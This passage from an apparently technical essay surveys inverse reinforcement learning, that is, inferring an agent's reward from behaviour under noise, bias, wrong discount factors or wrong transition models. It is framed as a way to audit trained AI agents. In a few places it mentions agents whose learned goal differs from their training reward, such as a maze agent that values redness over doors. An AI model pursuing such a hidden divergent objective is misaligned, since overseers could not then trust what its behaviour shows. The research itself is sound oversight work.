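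In the parcel robot's case, a varying β can lead an observer to reverse part of the robot's ranking. Suppose β is 1 in the lobby and 0.1 in the corridor. The robot carries the parcel on 69% of the time, as before, but then picks the office only 55% of the time. Suppose also that the observer assumes β = 1 throughout and knows that the storeroom and the walk are worth 0. The observer will infer from the 55% that the office is worth 0.2, and from the 69% that the desk is worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.62, which wrongly places the desk below the storeroom. If the office closes, the observer will expect the robot to carry the parcel on 65% of the time, but it will do so only 27% of the time.

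The observer still identifies the best policy, carrying the parcel to the office. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens whenever the agent has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often, so β can vary freely from state to state and the observer can still identify the optimal policy. A robot that looks only one step ahead doesn't meet this condition, because it usually takes the worse action in the lobby.

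A trained agent's β may vary between situations because training provides a lot of practice in common ones and little in rare ones. In an emergency, the agent may estimate values poorly and choose almost at random. An observer who assumes a constant β would interpret those choices as near-indifference. This would be a serious mistake in an audit, where rare situations with high stakes often matter most.

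Agents may also become more careful as the stakes rise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models an agent that incurs a cost when it acquires information before acting. An analyst observes the agent's behaviour in two or more environments and derives inequalities that its utility and information cost must satisfy. These inequalities give a set of possible utilities and costs, which reflects the remaining ambiguity better than a single estimate would. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses the problem of inferring both the players' rewards and their rationality in competitive games.

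### Biased agents

An agent can depart from optimality in ways other than choosing at random. Chan and colleagues simulated agents with various flaws in random decision problems, and every flaw but one sometimes helped an observer who knew about it. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. An agent with this bias perceived rewards on a logarithmic scale and could give extra weight to losses.

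One of their environments shows how a bias can help. An agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it and can reach either of two rewards. In some places beside a hole, a rational agent steps away from it whichever reward is larger. An optimistic agent, which overestimates its chance of a good outcome, heads for the larger reward and so reveals which one that is.

The advantage depends on having roughly the right model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who took every agent to be Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The errors were much larger than the differences in error between one correctly modelled bias and another. This observer could even do worse than someone who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. On the ice, a short-sighted agent may go to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. The observer assumes that the agent has considered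 both, and so concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller.

The short-sighted parcel robot shows how fast this can happen. Suppose we know that the desk is worth 1, and we think the office is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. We assume that the robot plans fully, with β = 1, and we have records only from the lobby. We then expect the robot to carry the parcel on 69% of the time if the office is worth 2, and 27% of the time if it is worth 0. The short-sighted robot actually carries it on 27% of the time whatever the office is worth. After ten typical runs, the odds are about 42 to 1 in favour of 0, so our probability for the true value, 2, has fallen from 50% to about 2%. An observer who knew that the robot looked only one step ahead would have stayed at 50%.

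The model of the bias needn't always be exact. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the observer modelled it as discounting the future too steeply, or the other way round. But each of these simulated agents had a single programmed bias, whereas a trained network may have several that interact.

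### Learning the planner from examples

An observer who doesn't know the agent's biases may be able to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Once the network imitates the agent's planning, the observer can hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the output matches the agent's behaviour.

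The method needs an assumption that restricts the planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they tested two versions of the method, each with a further assumption. In the first, the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks and trains the planner network on those. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal. In that version, the network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then the observer adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

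The experiments used 12 simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Six agents chose without added noise: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, two that overvalued immediate rewards, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were Boltzmann-noisy versions of these. The observer had 8,000 policies for each agent. When the rewards for some tasks were known, it used 7,000 of those policies to train the planner. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner earns by maximizing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

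| How the observer models the agent | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that starts near optimal, then adapts | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planning equations, no learning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

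Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues considered the benefit small compared with the accuracy lost by using a network to plan. The table supports this conclusion only for agents without noise. For the optimal agent, exact equations scored 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards 86.9%. When the agent was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise, the exact equations used the wrong model of it and scored only 8.7%, while the network approximated a suitable model and scored 91.4%.

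The experiment also demonstrates the planner–reward problem in practice. When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point and fitted the planner and rewards together from scratch, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version was better at predicting what the agents would do on new grids with the same rewards and different walls, so choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would have meant keeping the almost worthless rewards. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal.

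A more direct approach omits the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict reward from behaviour, which can be suboptimal in arbitrary ways. This requires a dataset with known rewards, which is hard to obtain for people because nobody can observe a person's true reward directly.

### Calibration with trained agents

An observer of an AI agent can know some parts of the behavioural model but not others. The operator of a language model sets the sampling temperature and can raise it by a known factor to make rare choices easier to measure. Suppose a model picks a certain next piece of text with log-odds of −7 against the alternative, or about once in 1,100 draws. Multiplying the temperature by four divides the log-odds by four, to −1.75, so the model picks that text about 15% of the time. The observer can estimate −1.75 from a modest number of draws and multiply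 by four to recover the original log-odds. But the temperature acts on scores that the network has already computed, so this experiment doesn't reveal how far ahead the network planned or how well training taught it to estimate values.

The observer can find those out with a task in which the agent's reward is known. Suppose we know that a robot values the office at 2 and the storeroom at 0, and it picks the office in 55% of 1,000 choices. The log-odds are 0.2, so β in the corridor is about 0.1, with a typical error of 0.03. If it also values the desk at 1 and carries the parcel on only 27% of the time, we can suspect that it looks one step ahead. We could measure its planning depth by repeating the test with offices at different distances, and measure how much β varies by repeating it in familiar and unfamiliar buildings.

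Developers could do this on a large scale by training many agents with the same architecture and training method but different rewards. They could fit a planner to those agents and then use it to infer another agent's objective. The result would be reliable only if that agent plans like the others, which is doubtful if it is larger or was trained by a different method.

Another problem is that an agent's training reward may not be its objective, as Brown and Young's agents demonstrated. Shah and colleagues programmed the reward into each simulated agent, so their labels were correct. If developers label each calibration agent with its training reward, they will learn how training rewards lead to behaviour, including whether training tends to instil a different goal. They can then work backwards from an agent's behaviour to the training reward that would probably have produced it. That could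 help an outside auditor who doesn't know how a company trained its system, but it doesn't establish what the system is now pursuing.

### Watching the agent learn

The training process can be a source of data. An agent's mistakes can reveal how bad those mistakes are, and an agent makes many more of them while learning than once it is fully trained. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer the reward from a sequence of policies an agent had during training. They assume that each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases the expected discounted reward.

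They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which region of a grid the agent is in. Let ω be the list of unknown weights, and let G be the matrix that gives the effect of each policy parameter on the expected discounted amount of each feature. One update then changes the parameters by

Δ = αGω

where α is the learning rate. This relation is linear in the reward, unlike the relation between a reward and a finished policy, so the comparison with deconvolution is unusually close. With a single parameter and a single weight, H is αG, and dividing Δ by H recovers ω. When H is near zero the division amplifies errors, and Ramponi and colleagues prove error bounds that grow without limit as the matrix they have to invert approaches one with no inverse. For such cases they suggest adding a penalty on large weights. In the one-weight case this changes the estimate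 to HΔ/(H² + λ), which is the Wiener estimate with the penalty λ in place of N/S.

If the learning rates are unknown, the scale of the reward is again ambiguous, because the updates depend only on the product αω. The sign is ambiguous too, because an agent that moves downhill on the negated reward makes the same updates. A developer who has the training code can resolve both ambiguities by reading it, but there is rarely an equivalent for people or animals.

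In practice, the observer may have to estimate the policies, the learning rates and G from recorded behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues tested this on a small grid with four learning algorithms, including some that don't follow the gradient, and recovered useful weights from all four. They also applied the method to simulated robots learning two movement tasks, using updates 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy. A new agent trained on the inferred reward scored well on the original reward in both tasks, although it learned more slowly in one of them. The method recovers the reward that drove the updates. Developers already have that reward if they wrote it down, so the method would help them most where the reward is only implicit, for example in the judgements of human raters.

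Without an assumption about how the agent learns, its learning history may reveal much less. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time. An observer can predict good actions for such an agent by copying its most recent choice in each state. But no method of estimating the sizes of the rewards becomes accurate for every no-regret learner. One reason is that a learner may happen to take the best action from the start. It then has no regret, and like any optimal agent it doesn't reveal how much worse the alternatives are.

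Inference works better when the agent is a learner that chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to value estimates that gradually become correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can recover the values from the frequencies of the agent's actions, with an average error that shrinks over time. In the simplest case, with a single state, the observer must also know the sum of the rewards, because they can infer only the differences between rewards from the frequencies.

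## When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

Calibration can make an observer's behavioural model more accurate, but any model of a large neural network will leave something out. Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong model can lead the observer to infer a completely wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the model. The two results are compatible, partly because they measure the error in a reward differently.

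### Measuring the error in a reward

Squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the true and inferred rewards, is the obvious measure but a misleading one. Suppose the parcel robot is in a hall with the desk, the office and the storeroom each one step away. The true rewards for delivering to them are 1, 2 and 0 respectively, and every delivery ends the task.

| Inferred rewards (desk, office, storeroom) | Squared distance | STARC distance |
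|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 0 | 405 | 0 |
| 1.2, 2, 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 8 | 1 |

The first row has by far the largest squared distance from the true rewards, although it ranks every policy correctly. The rewards in the last row rank every policy backwards. Dividing both these rewards and the true ones by 100 would shrink the squared distance between them to 0.0008 without changing that ranking.

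*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also rejects two practical tests of an inferred reward. Checking the reward on held-out data covers only situations like those in the data, and an agent that optimises the reward will move into other situations. Training a new agent on the inferred reward and scoring it by the true one takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may result from poor training rather than a wrong reward.

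Their alternative, standardised reward comparison (STARC), first removes the differences that don't affect the ranking. In the version Skalse and Abate use, we take all the rewards that differ from a given one only by shaping and redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the hall, this means subtracting the average, so 1, 2, 0 becomes 0, 1, −1. We then divide by the length, here √2, so that scale no longer matters. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between two rewards treated this way.

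If θ is the angle between the two standardised rewards, the distance equals sin(θ/2). It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. A reward that is indifferent between all policies is at distance 0.5 from every other reward. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but their formula gives 0.71 for a right angle and 0.5 for 60 degrees.)

The reason to prefer this measure is its connection to *regret*, the true value lost by choosing one policy over another. Suppose policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ according to the inferred reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from π₁ to π₂ then loses at most

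U × (best true value − worst true value) × STARC distance

where U depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. In the third row of the table, the office is worth 1 under the inferred reward, and so is a coin toss between the desk and the storeroom. Their true values are 2 and 0.5. The switch loses 1.5, or three quarters of the whole range.

There is a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the range times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both bounds is within constant factors of STARC. EPIC, an earlier and widely used measure, has neither bound, and it can assign nearly the maximum distance to two rewards that differ only by redistribution. These results hold for a single environment and discount factor, so a reward at distance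 0 may still rank policies wrongly if either changes.

### Which agents does a model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate call an assumed model *ε-robust* to the true one if, whatever the agent's real reward is, every reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour under the assumed model lies within ε of that reward. The same bound must hold if the assumed model is correct, and the assumed model must be able to produce every policy the agent might follow.

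For the Boltzmann model, the agents that qualify are exactly those that behave as a Boltzmann-rational agent would if its reward were within ε of the real one. An agent with a different constant β from the one assumed passes this test for any ε, because changing β only rescales the reward. The short-sighted parcel robot fails badly because it acts like a robot that plans ahead and values the office at 0 and the storeroom at −2, and this reward ranks the desk above the office.

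The same characterisation holds for maximum causal entropy. When ε is small enough, the optimality model tolerates no error, except in an environment with one state and two actions. In any other environment, rewards with the same optimal policies can rank other policies differently, so the observer can infer a reward that ranks some policies wrongly even when the model of the agent is right.

### Tiny rewards and the direction of a preference

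An observer would like a small change in the agent's policy to cause only a small change in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that this holds exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property, for any size of policy change and any tolerance below 1 on the change in reward. This result covers the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, which are both continuous.

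The proof uses a tiny reward and its negative. Suppose the parcel robot has β = 1 and values the office 0.01 more than the storeroom. It picks the office 50.25% of the time. If it values the storeroom 0.01 more instead, it picks the office 49.75% of the time. The policies differ by half a percentage point, but the STARC distance between the rewards is 1. Chance variation alone can hide such a preference, because an observer needs about 160,000 observations to put the estimate two standard errors away from indifference.

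If the model is also slightly wrong, even that many observations won't help. Suppose the storeroom is on the left, and the robot has a habit of turning left that shifts half a percentage point of its choices to the storeroom. The observed frequency settles at 49.75%, and an observer who doesn't know about the habit becomes increasingly certain of the wrong preference.

Here the signal is so weak that a fixed error is larger than it. In the earlier examples, noise was amplified because H was small, but here H = βp(1 − p) is close to its maximum because the robot's p is near 50%. A Wiener-style estimate would shrink towards zero, and an estimate of exactly zero would be off by 0.5, which is better than 1.

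Ruling out tiny rewards by setting a minimum length does not solve the problem. We can add 90 to the reward for carrying the parcel into the corridor and subtract 100 from the reward for each of the two deliveries there. At γ = 0.9 this is potential shaping, so the robot behaves as before, but the reward is now very long. The theorem therefore still applies if the observer considers all rewards of some fixed length and no others.

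The minimum has to apply to the reward after we remove shaping and redistribution. Even then, if rewards are large, different reward functions can produce nearly the same policy. In the hall, a robot with β = 1 and rewards of 10, 20 and 0 for the desk, office and storeroom goes to the office more than 99.99% of the time. So does one with rewards of 0, 20 and 10. The two policies differ by less than 0.005 percentage points, while the STARC distance between the reward functions is 0.5.

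In a finite environment, the Boltzmann model becomes stable if the reduced reward has both a lower and an upper limit. Different reduced rewards always produce different policies, and on a closed and bounded set this ensures that sufficiently close policies come from close reduced rewards. How close the policies must be depends on the limits, and the hall example suggests that they must be very close if the limits are wide.

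### A wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of a wrong discount factor with three states, which we can take to be the lobby, the corridor and a finished state. The robot either ends the task at the desk or walks through the corridor to the office. (There is no storeroom this time.) Take any reward, add γ₁x to the step into the corridor and subtract x from the delivery to the office. At a discount factor of γ₁ the two changes cancel. At γ₂, the value of the route to the office changes by

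(γ₁ − γ₂)x

and since x can be any number, this term can outweigh everything else.

For example, let γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.89 and x = −100.

| Reward | Desk | Walk | Office | Value of the office route at 0.9 | Value at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.78 |
| Changed | 1 | −90 | 102 | 1.8 | 0.78 |

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell these rewards apart. An agent whose discount factor is really 0.89 would go to the office under the original reward and to the desk under the changed one.

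The theorem covers any behavioural model that gives the same policy to rewards that differ only by shaping at the model's own discount factor. All three standard models meet this condition. The theorem also requires that the agent's action affects where it goes next in at least one state, and that the observer considers every possible reward. Under these conditions, a model with the wrong discount factor is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds however close the two discount factors are, and whichever discount factor we use to measure the distance between rewards.

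The limit of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. The proof constructs two rewards with opposite rankings that lead to the same behaviour. These rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so any reward the observer infers is at least 0.5 from one of them.

Despite the theorem, a small error in the discount factor may be nearly harmless when rewards are of ordinary size. The example needed rewards of −90 and 102 to exploit an error of 0.01, and halving the error would require x to be twice as large. With the original rewards, an observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and knows that the walk is worth 0, infers 1.98 for the office instead of 2.

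Still, a large negative reward followed by a slightly larger positive one is a common pattern. It occurs when an agent puts a lot of effort into preparation before it gets a result, and whether the preparation is worthwhile may depend on the second decimal place of γ. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class of rewards could avoid some of these failures, but warn that the observer must then make sure the class still contains the true reward.

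### Wrong beliefs about the environment

A similar failure occurs when the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate's example is a square grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. The agent always moves in its chosen direction on a firm floor, but on a slippery floor it does so only one time in three and otherwise moves diagonally to one side or the other.

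| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under either reward. For B, the calculation is (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Under both rewards, choosing "left" earns −1 on average and choosing "up" or "down" earns 0, so the two agents behave identically. On the firm floor, the agent with reward A goes right and the one with reward B goes left.

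The corresponding theorem applies to any model that is unaffected by redistributing reward over next states, provided the observer allows every reward function of the state, action and next state. If the true and assumed transition probabilities differ for even one action in one state, the model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Again, the required rewards grow as the discrepancy shrinks. For example, if the floor deflects the agent only 1% of the time, the diagonal rewards in B have to be 199 and −199.

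Forbidding rewards that depend on the next state would rule out redistribution, but the function f would still be free, because the formula for compatible rewards contains the expected value of f after the action. This expected value changes with the transition probabilities.

An observer can also be wrong about what the agent was able to do. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 paper by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that a wrong *choice set*, the options the observer thinks were available, can have catastrophic effects. Suppose the office is closed, and the parcel robot knows this but the observer doesn't. With β = 1, the robot carries the parcel on from the lobby 27% of the time, and then always to the storeroom. The observer sees the robot pass up the office every time and concludes that it very strongly dislikes the office, which is actually the most valuable destination in the building.

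Mistakes like this could easily happen with software agents. A log may list the tools an agent used without recording that another tool was returning errors, or that the agent had been told not to use it.

Skalse and Abate point to an algorithm by Viano and colleagues (2021) designed to reduce the effect of wrong transition probabilities in general. An experimenter who builds the test environment knows its true transition probabilities, which removes one source of error. It is harder to establish what the agent believes those probabilities are.

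### The case for stability

Hong and colleagues start with a negative result of their own, for an observer who fits reward parameters by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the agent's actions.

Hong and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong model of the agent can lead to badly wrong inferences. Their result holds for any decision problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of records. However small a divergence from the model we allow, there is an agent that stays within it in every state and for every reward, and for which each recorded action is the most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

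In their illustration, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether it favours low or high numbers. Suppose θ is near 0, so the agent favours low numbers, but it also overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the agent's policy is almost exactly what the model predicts. But if the only recorded action is 1, the observer infers that θ is near 1.

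Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and I agree. The agent's quirk has to affect exactly the actions that were recorded, so whoever constructs the agent has to see the records first. More observations of such an agent would usually expose the mistake.

Their positive result assumes that the policy is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. With one parameter θ, this means that the graph of log π(a | s) against θ curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. If D is the KL divergence at the true parameter, averaged over the states the agent visits, then

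expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

The published proof averages one term as if the agent had acted on the inferred parameter instead of the true one, but for unlimited data a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let A(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the agent's actions. The observer infers the parameter θ̃ that maximises A. Because of the curvature, A is lower at the true parameter θ* by at least (c/2)|θ̃ − θ*|². No model can fit the actions better on average than the agent's real policy, and A(θ*) falls short of that best possible fit by exactly D. A(θ̃) therefore exceeds A(θ*) by at most D, so (c/2)|θ̃ − θ*|² ≤ D, which gives the bound.

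The constant c is the counterpart of the smallest squared gain in deconvolution. For a recording Y = HX + n with Gaussian noise, the log-probability of the recording has a curvature of H²/N as a function of X, so with N = 1 the curvature is H². For a Boltzmann choice between two actions, it is β²p(1 − p), the information per choice that we calculated earlier. Since c has to hold for every gap that the observer considers possible, the largest gap determines it. With β = 1:

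| Largest gap allowed | c | 2/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 300 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 44,000 |

With no limit on the gap, c is 0 and the bound disappears.

As stated, the assumption also requires curvature in every state, which many ordinary decision problems lack. For example, if the storeroom's reward is the unknown parameter, the Boltzmann-rational parcel robot behaves the same way in the lobby for any value from 0 to 1.9, so the graph there is flat and c is 0. The short argument above requires curvature only in the average A, so the robot's choices in the corridor could provide the curvature missing in the lobby. Hong and colleagues expect that a weaker assumption would be enough.

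They also give an example in which the curvature has the wrong sign. In a small grid, moving up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the agent move up is left with two separate ranges for the parameter.

For two kinds of bias, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence itself. If the agent has A actions and rewards no larger than R, and discounts at γ* while the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

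2AR|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

For wrong beliefs about transitions, the bound is 2AR/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference in the probabilities. Both bounds go to zero as the bias does. They are also proportional to R, so they don't contradict the theorems about arbitrarily close parameters, which let R grow as the bias shrinks. The bounds are very loose. For the three-state robot with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7, while the actual divergence in the lobby with β = 1 is about 0.00004.

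### Experiments with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three settings. In the first, an agent crossed an 8 × 4 grid towards a goal worth 3, avoiding lava, and could stop early at a waypoint worth 1. Its moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer assumed the agent was noisily optimal and inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The real agent either underestimated the chance of going astray or discounted the future too steeply. On three maps, the error in the inferred value grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally.

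The second setting was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. One set of agents misjudged the strength of the sideways thrusters. Another set came from earlier stages of training, before the agents had learned the task. Small divergences were again associated with small errors in the inferred position.

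For the third, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ten players, treated it as the true human policy, and gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

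These results are encouraging for the kinds of bias they cover, which are much more natural than a quirk added to the recorded actions. But in every experiment, the observer already knew the form of the reward and estimated only a single number. Changing a landing pad's position can't add a large cost that a later gain cancels, and it changes what a competent player does almost everywhere. The experiments therefore don't test the kinds of error that an inferred reward is most likely to have.

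The series of models in the human study also improved more directly than models would in real research. Each one mixed near-optimal play with the correct model, so every step went straight towards the truth. A researcher who corrects one bias but leaves two others in place may move in a less helpful direction.

The agents from earlier stages of training were frozen, so their policies didn't change while the observer watched. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that work on modelling flawed demonstrators generally assumes a fixed policy. An agent that is still learning breaks this assumption, and Hong and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that case.

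### Why the two conclusions differ

Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward the agent could have, so a single bad pair of rewards breaks it. Hong and colleagues bound the error only for the agent the observer is watching. They also assume that only one set of parameters fits best, which excludes shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds.

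The choice of distance matters just as much. In the example of the robot with the habit of turning left, the true gap was 0.01 and the observer inferred −0.01, so the squared error is 0.0004. The KL divergence is 0.00005, and if the observer allows gaps of up to 1, Hong and colleagues' bound on the squared error is about 0.0005. The bound holds and the inferred gap is close to the true one, but the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible.

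Which of these measures matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward. An error of 0.02 in the gap is negligible for predicting how the same robot will behave in the same building. But if a developer builds a more consistent successor with the same rewards and β = 1,000, it will pick the office 99.995% of the time, while the inferred reward predicts that it will almost never do so. Hong and colleagues chose to measure the error in the parameters because some test environment can always magnify a small disagreement between two rewards. An auditor worried about unfamiliar environments has to take that possibility seriously.

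I think a slightly wrong model is a manageable problem when the reward has a few parameters of known and moderate size, each with a visible effect on behaviour. I wouldn't assume the same for a reward function with thousands of free values. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites Hong and colleagues' paper, along with earlier work by Skalse and Abate, as evidence that reward inference can be brittle. Hong and colleagues interpret their own results less pessimistically.

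### What more data can and cannot fix

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates two ways in which an observer's model can be wrong. *Statistical misspecification* means the observer's class of functions can't represent the right policy or values, and a more flexible class may fix it. *Behavioural misspecification* means the agent doesn't follow the assumed decision rule. The observer's method still converges to a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's. The paper's error bounds assume that the agent follows the rule.

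Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a guarantee that survives one kind of behavioural misspecification. Their observer chooses which of several environments to watch the agent in. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the agent follows the maximum causal entropy model in each environment, but for a reward slightly different from its real one. They measure success by how much value a policy loses, under the real reward, if it is optimal for the inferred one. Up to a constant factor, this loss is at most

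(estimation error) + (the agent's own loss)

The estimation error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The agent's own loss is the value it gives up by acting on the slightly different reward, and no amount of data removes it. The inferred reward is thus about as good a guide as the agent's own behaviour. A wrong β is a special case. The agent's loss then grows at most with the square of the relative error in β, so an error of 10% contributes a hundredth as much as an error of 100% would. (It contributes something because Villin and colleagues include the bonus for randomness in the value.)

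They also improve on a single constant c by calculating the curvature separately for each combination of reward weights. If the curvature is zero in an environment, demonstrations there carry no information about that combination, and if it is small, an estimate needs many demonstrations. After watching the agent in one environment, the observer next picks the environment that adds the most information about combinations where information is still lacking. This method reached the same reward quality with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. In deconvolution terms, the observer chooses a second blur that preserves the frequencies the first one nearly erased.

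The guarantee holds only if one nearby reward explains the agent's behaviour in every environment. The short-sighted parcel robot breaks this condition, and an experimenter could detect it. In the original building, the robot behaves as if it values the desk at 1 and the office at 0. Suppose the experimenter moves the office next to the lobby, so that the robot can earn the office's reward of 2 in one step. A robot with the inferred values would choose the office over the desk 27% of the time, but the short-sighted robot will choose it 73% of the time.

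## Prior assumptions as the remedy, and what they cost

Moving the office reveals that the robot is short-sighted because it creates a choice that didn't exist in the old building. An observer who has only old records can't create new choices, so they usually handle the parts of a reward that barely show in the records by assuming a prior over rewards. The prior plays the same role as the signal power S in the Wiener filter.

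### The Wiener gain for a reward

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and the reward of each is a weighted sum of its features, such as how heavy a parcel is. One feature has an unknown weight θ. If the options differ by d in that feature and are otherwise alike, their values differ by θd. If the agent picks the first option with probability p, one choice carries information β²p(1 − p) about this difference in value, as we saw earlier. The difference changes d times as fast as θ, so the choice carries information β²p(1 − p)d² about θ. Let w be p(1 − p), which we treat as constant near the estimate, and let e be the average of d². Then n choices carry information nβ²we about θ, and together they work like a single measurement of θ with an error variance of 1/(nβ²we).

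Now suppose that our prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the raw estimate by

nβ²we / (nβ²we + 1/σ²)

The Wiener filter multiplies the naive estimate by this share, where σ² is the signal power and 1/(nβ²we) is the noise power after division by H. The posterior variance is 1/(nβ²we + 1/σ²). The results below use n = 1,000, β = 1, w = 0.25 and σ² = 1.

| e | Share of the raw estimate kept | Posterior standard deviation |
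|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

If the options either match in the feature or differ by 1, then e is the fraction of choices in which they differ. The second row is a feature that matters in one choice out of 250, and the third is one that matters in one out of 25,000. (In longer tasks, d is the difference in the discounted amount of the feature that the agent can expect after each action. This depends on its later choices, so the formula is only a local approximation.)

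With several features, the same formula applies to combinations of them. Suppose the agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where the doors were red really values doors at 0.4 and redness at 0. We watch it choose 1,000 times between a door and some other object. In 998 choices the door is red and the other object isn't, and in the remaining two the colours are swapped. The sum of the two weights affects nearly every choice, so we estimate it well. Their difference affects only two choices, so e = 0.004 and the prior halves our estimate of the difference. On average we infer about 0.3 for doors and 0.1 for redness.

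If the colours are never swapped, e is 0 for the difference, and we infer 0.2 for each weight however long we watch. This estimate wrongly predicts that the agent will be indifferent between a blue door and a red key.

### The assumed β also sets the trust in the data

Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies, but their theorem applies when data is unlimited and there is no prior. With a prior and finite data, β appears in the formula above and affects some features much more than others.

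Suppose the true β is 1. One feature has a weight of 0.2 and e = 1, and another has a weight of 0.6 but e = 0.004. These are the average estimates from 1,000 choices, with σ² = 1.

| Assumed β | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An observer who assumes β = 0.1 believes that the agent's choices are very noisy, so the prior dominates the estimate wherever data are scarce. The rare feature, which really matters three times as much as the common one, then seems to matter far less. An observer who assumes β = 10 gets the ratio right on average but filters out almost none of the noise. β and the prior's width σ affect the share kept only through their product βσ, so doubling either one changes that share by the same amount.

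### What common priors assume about objectives

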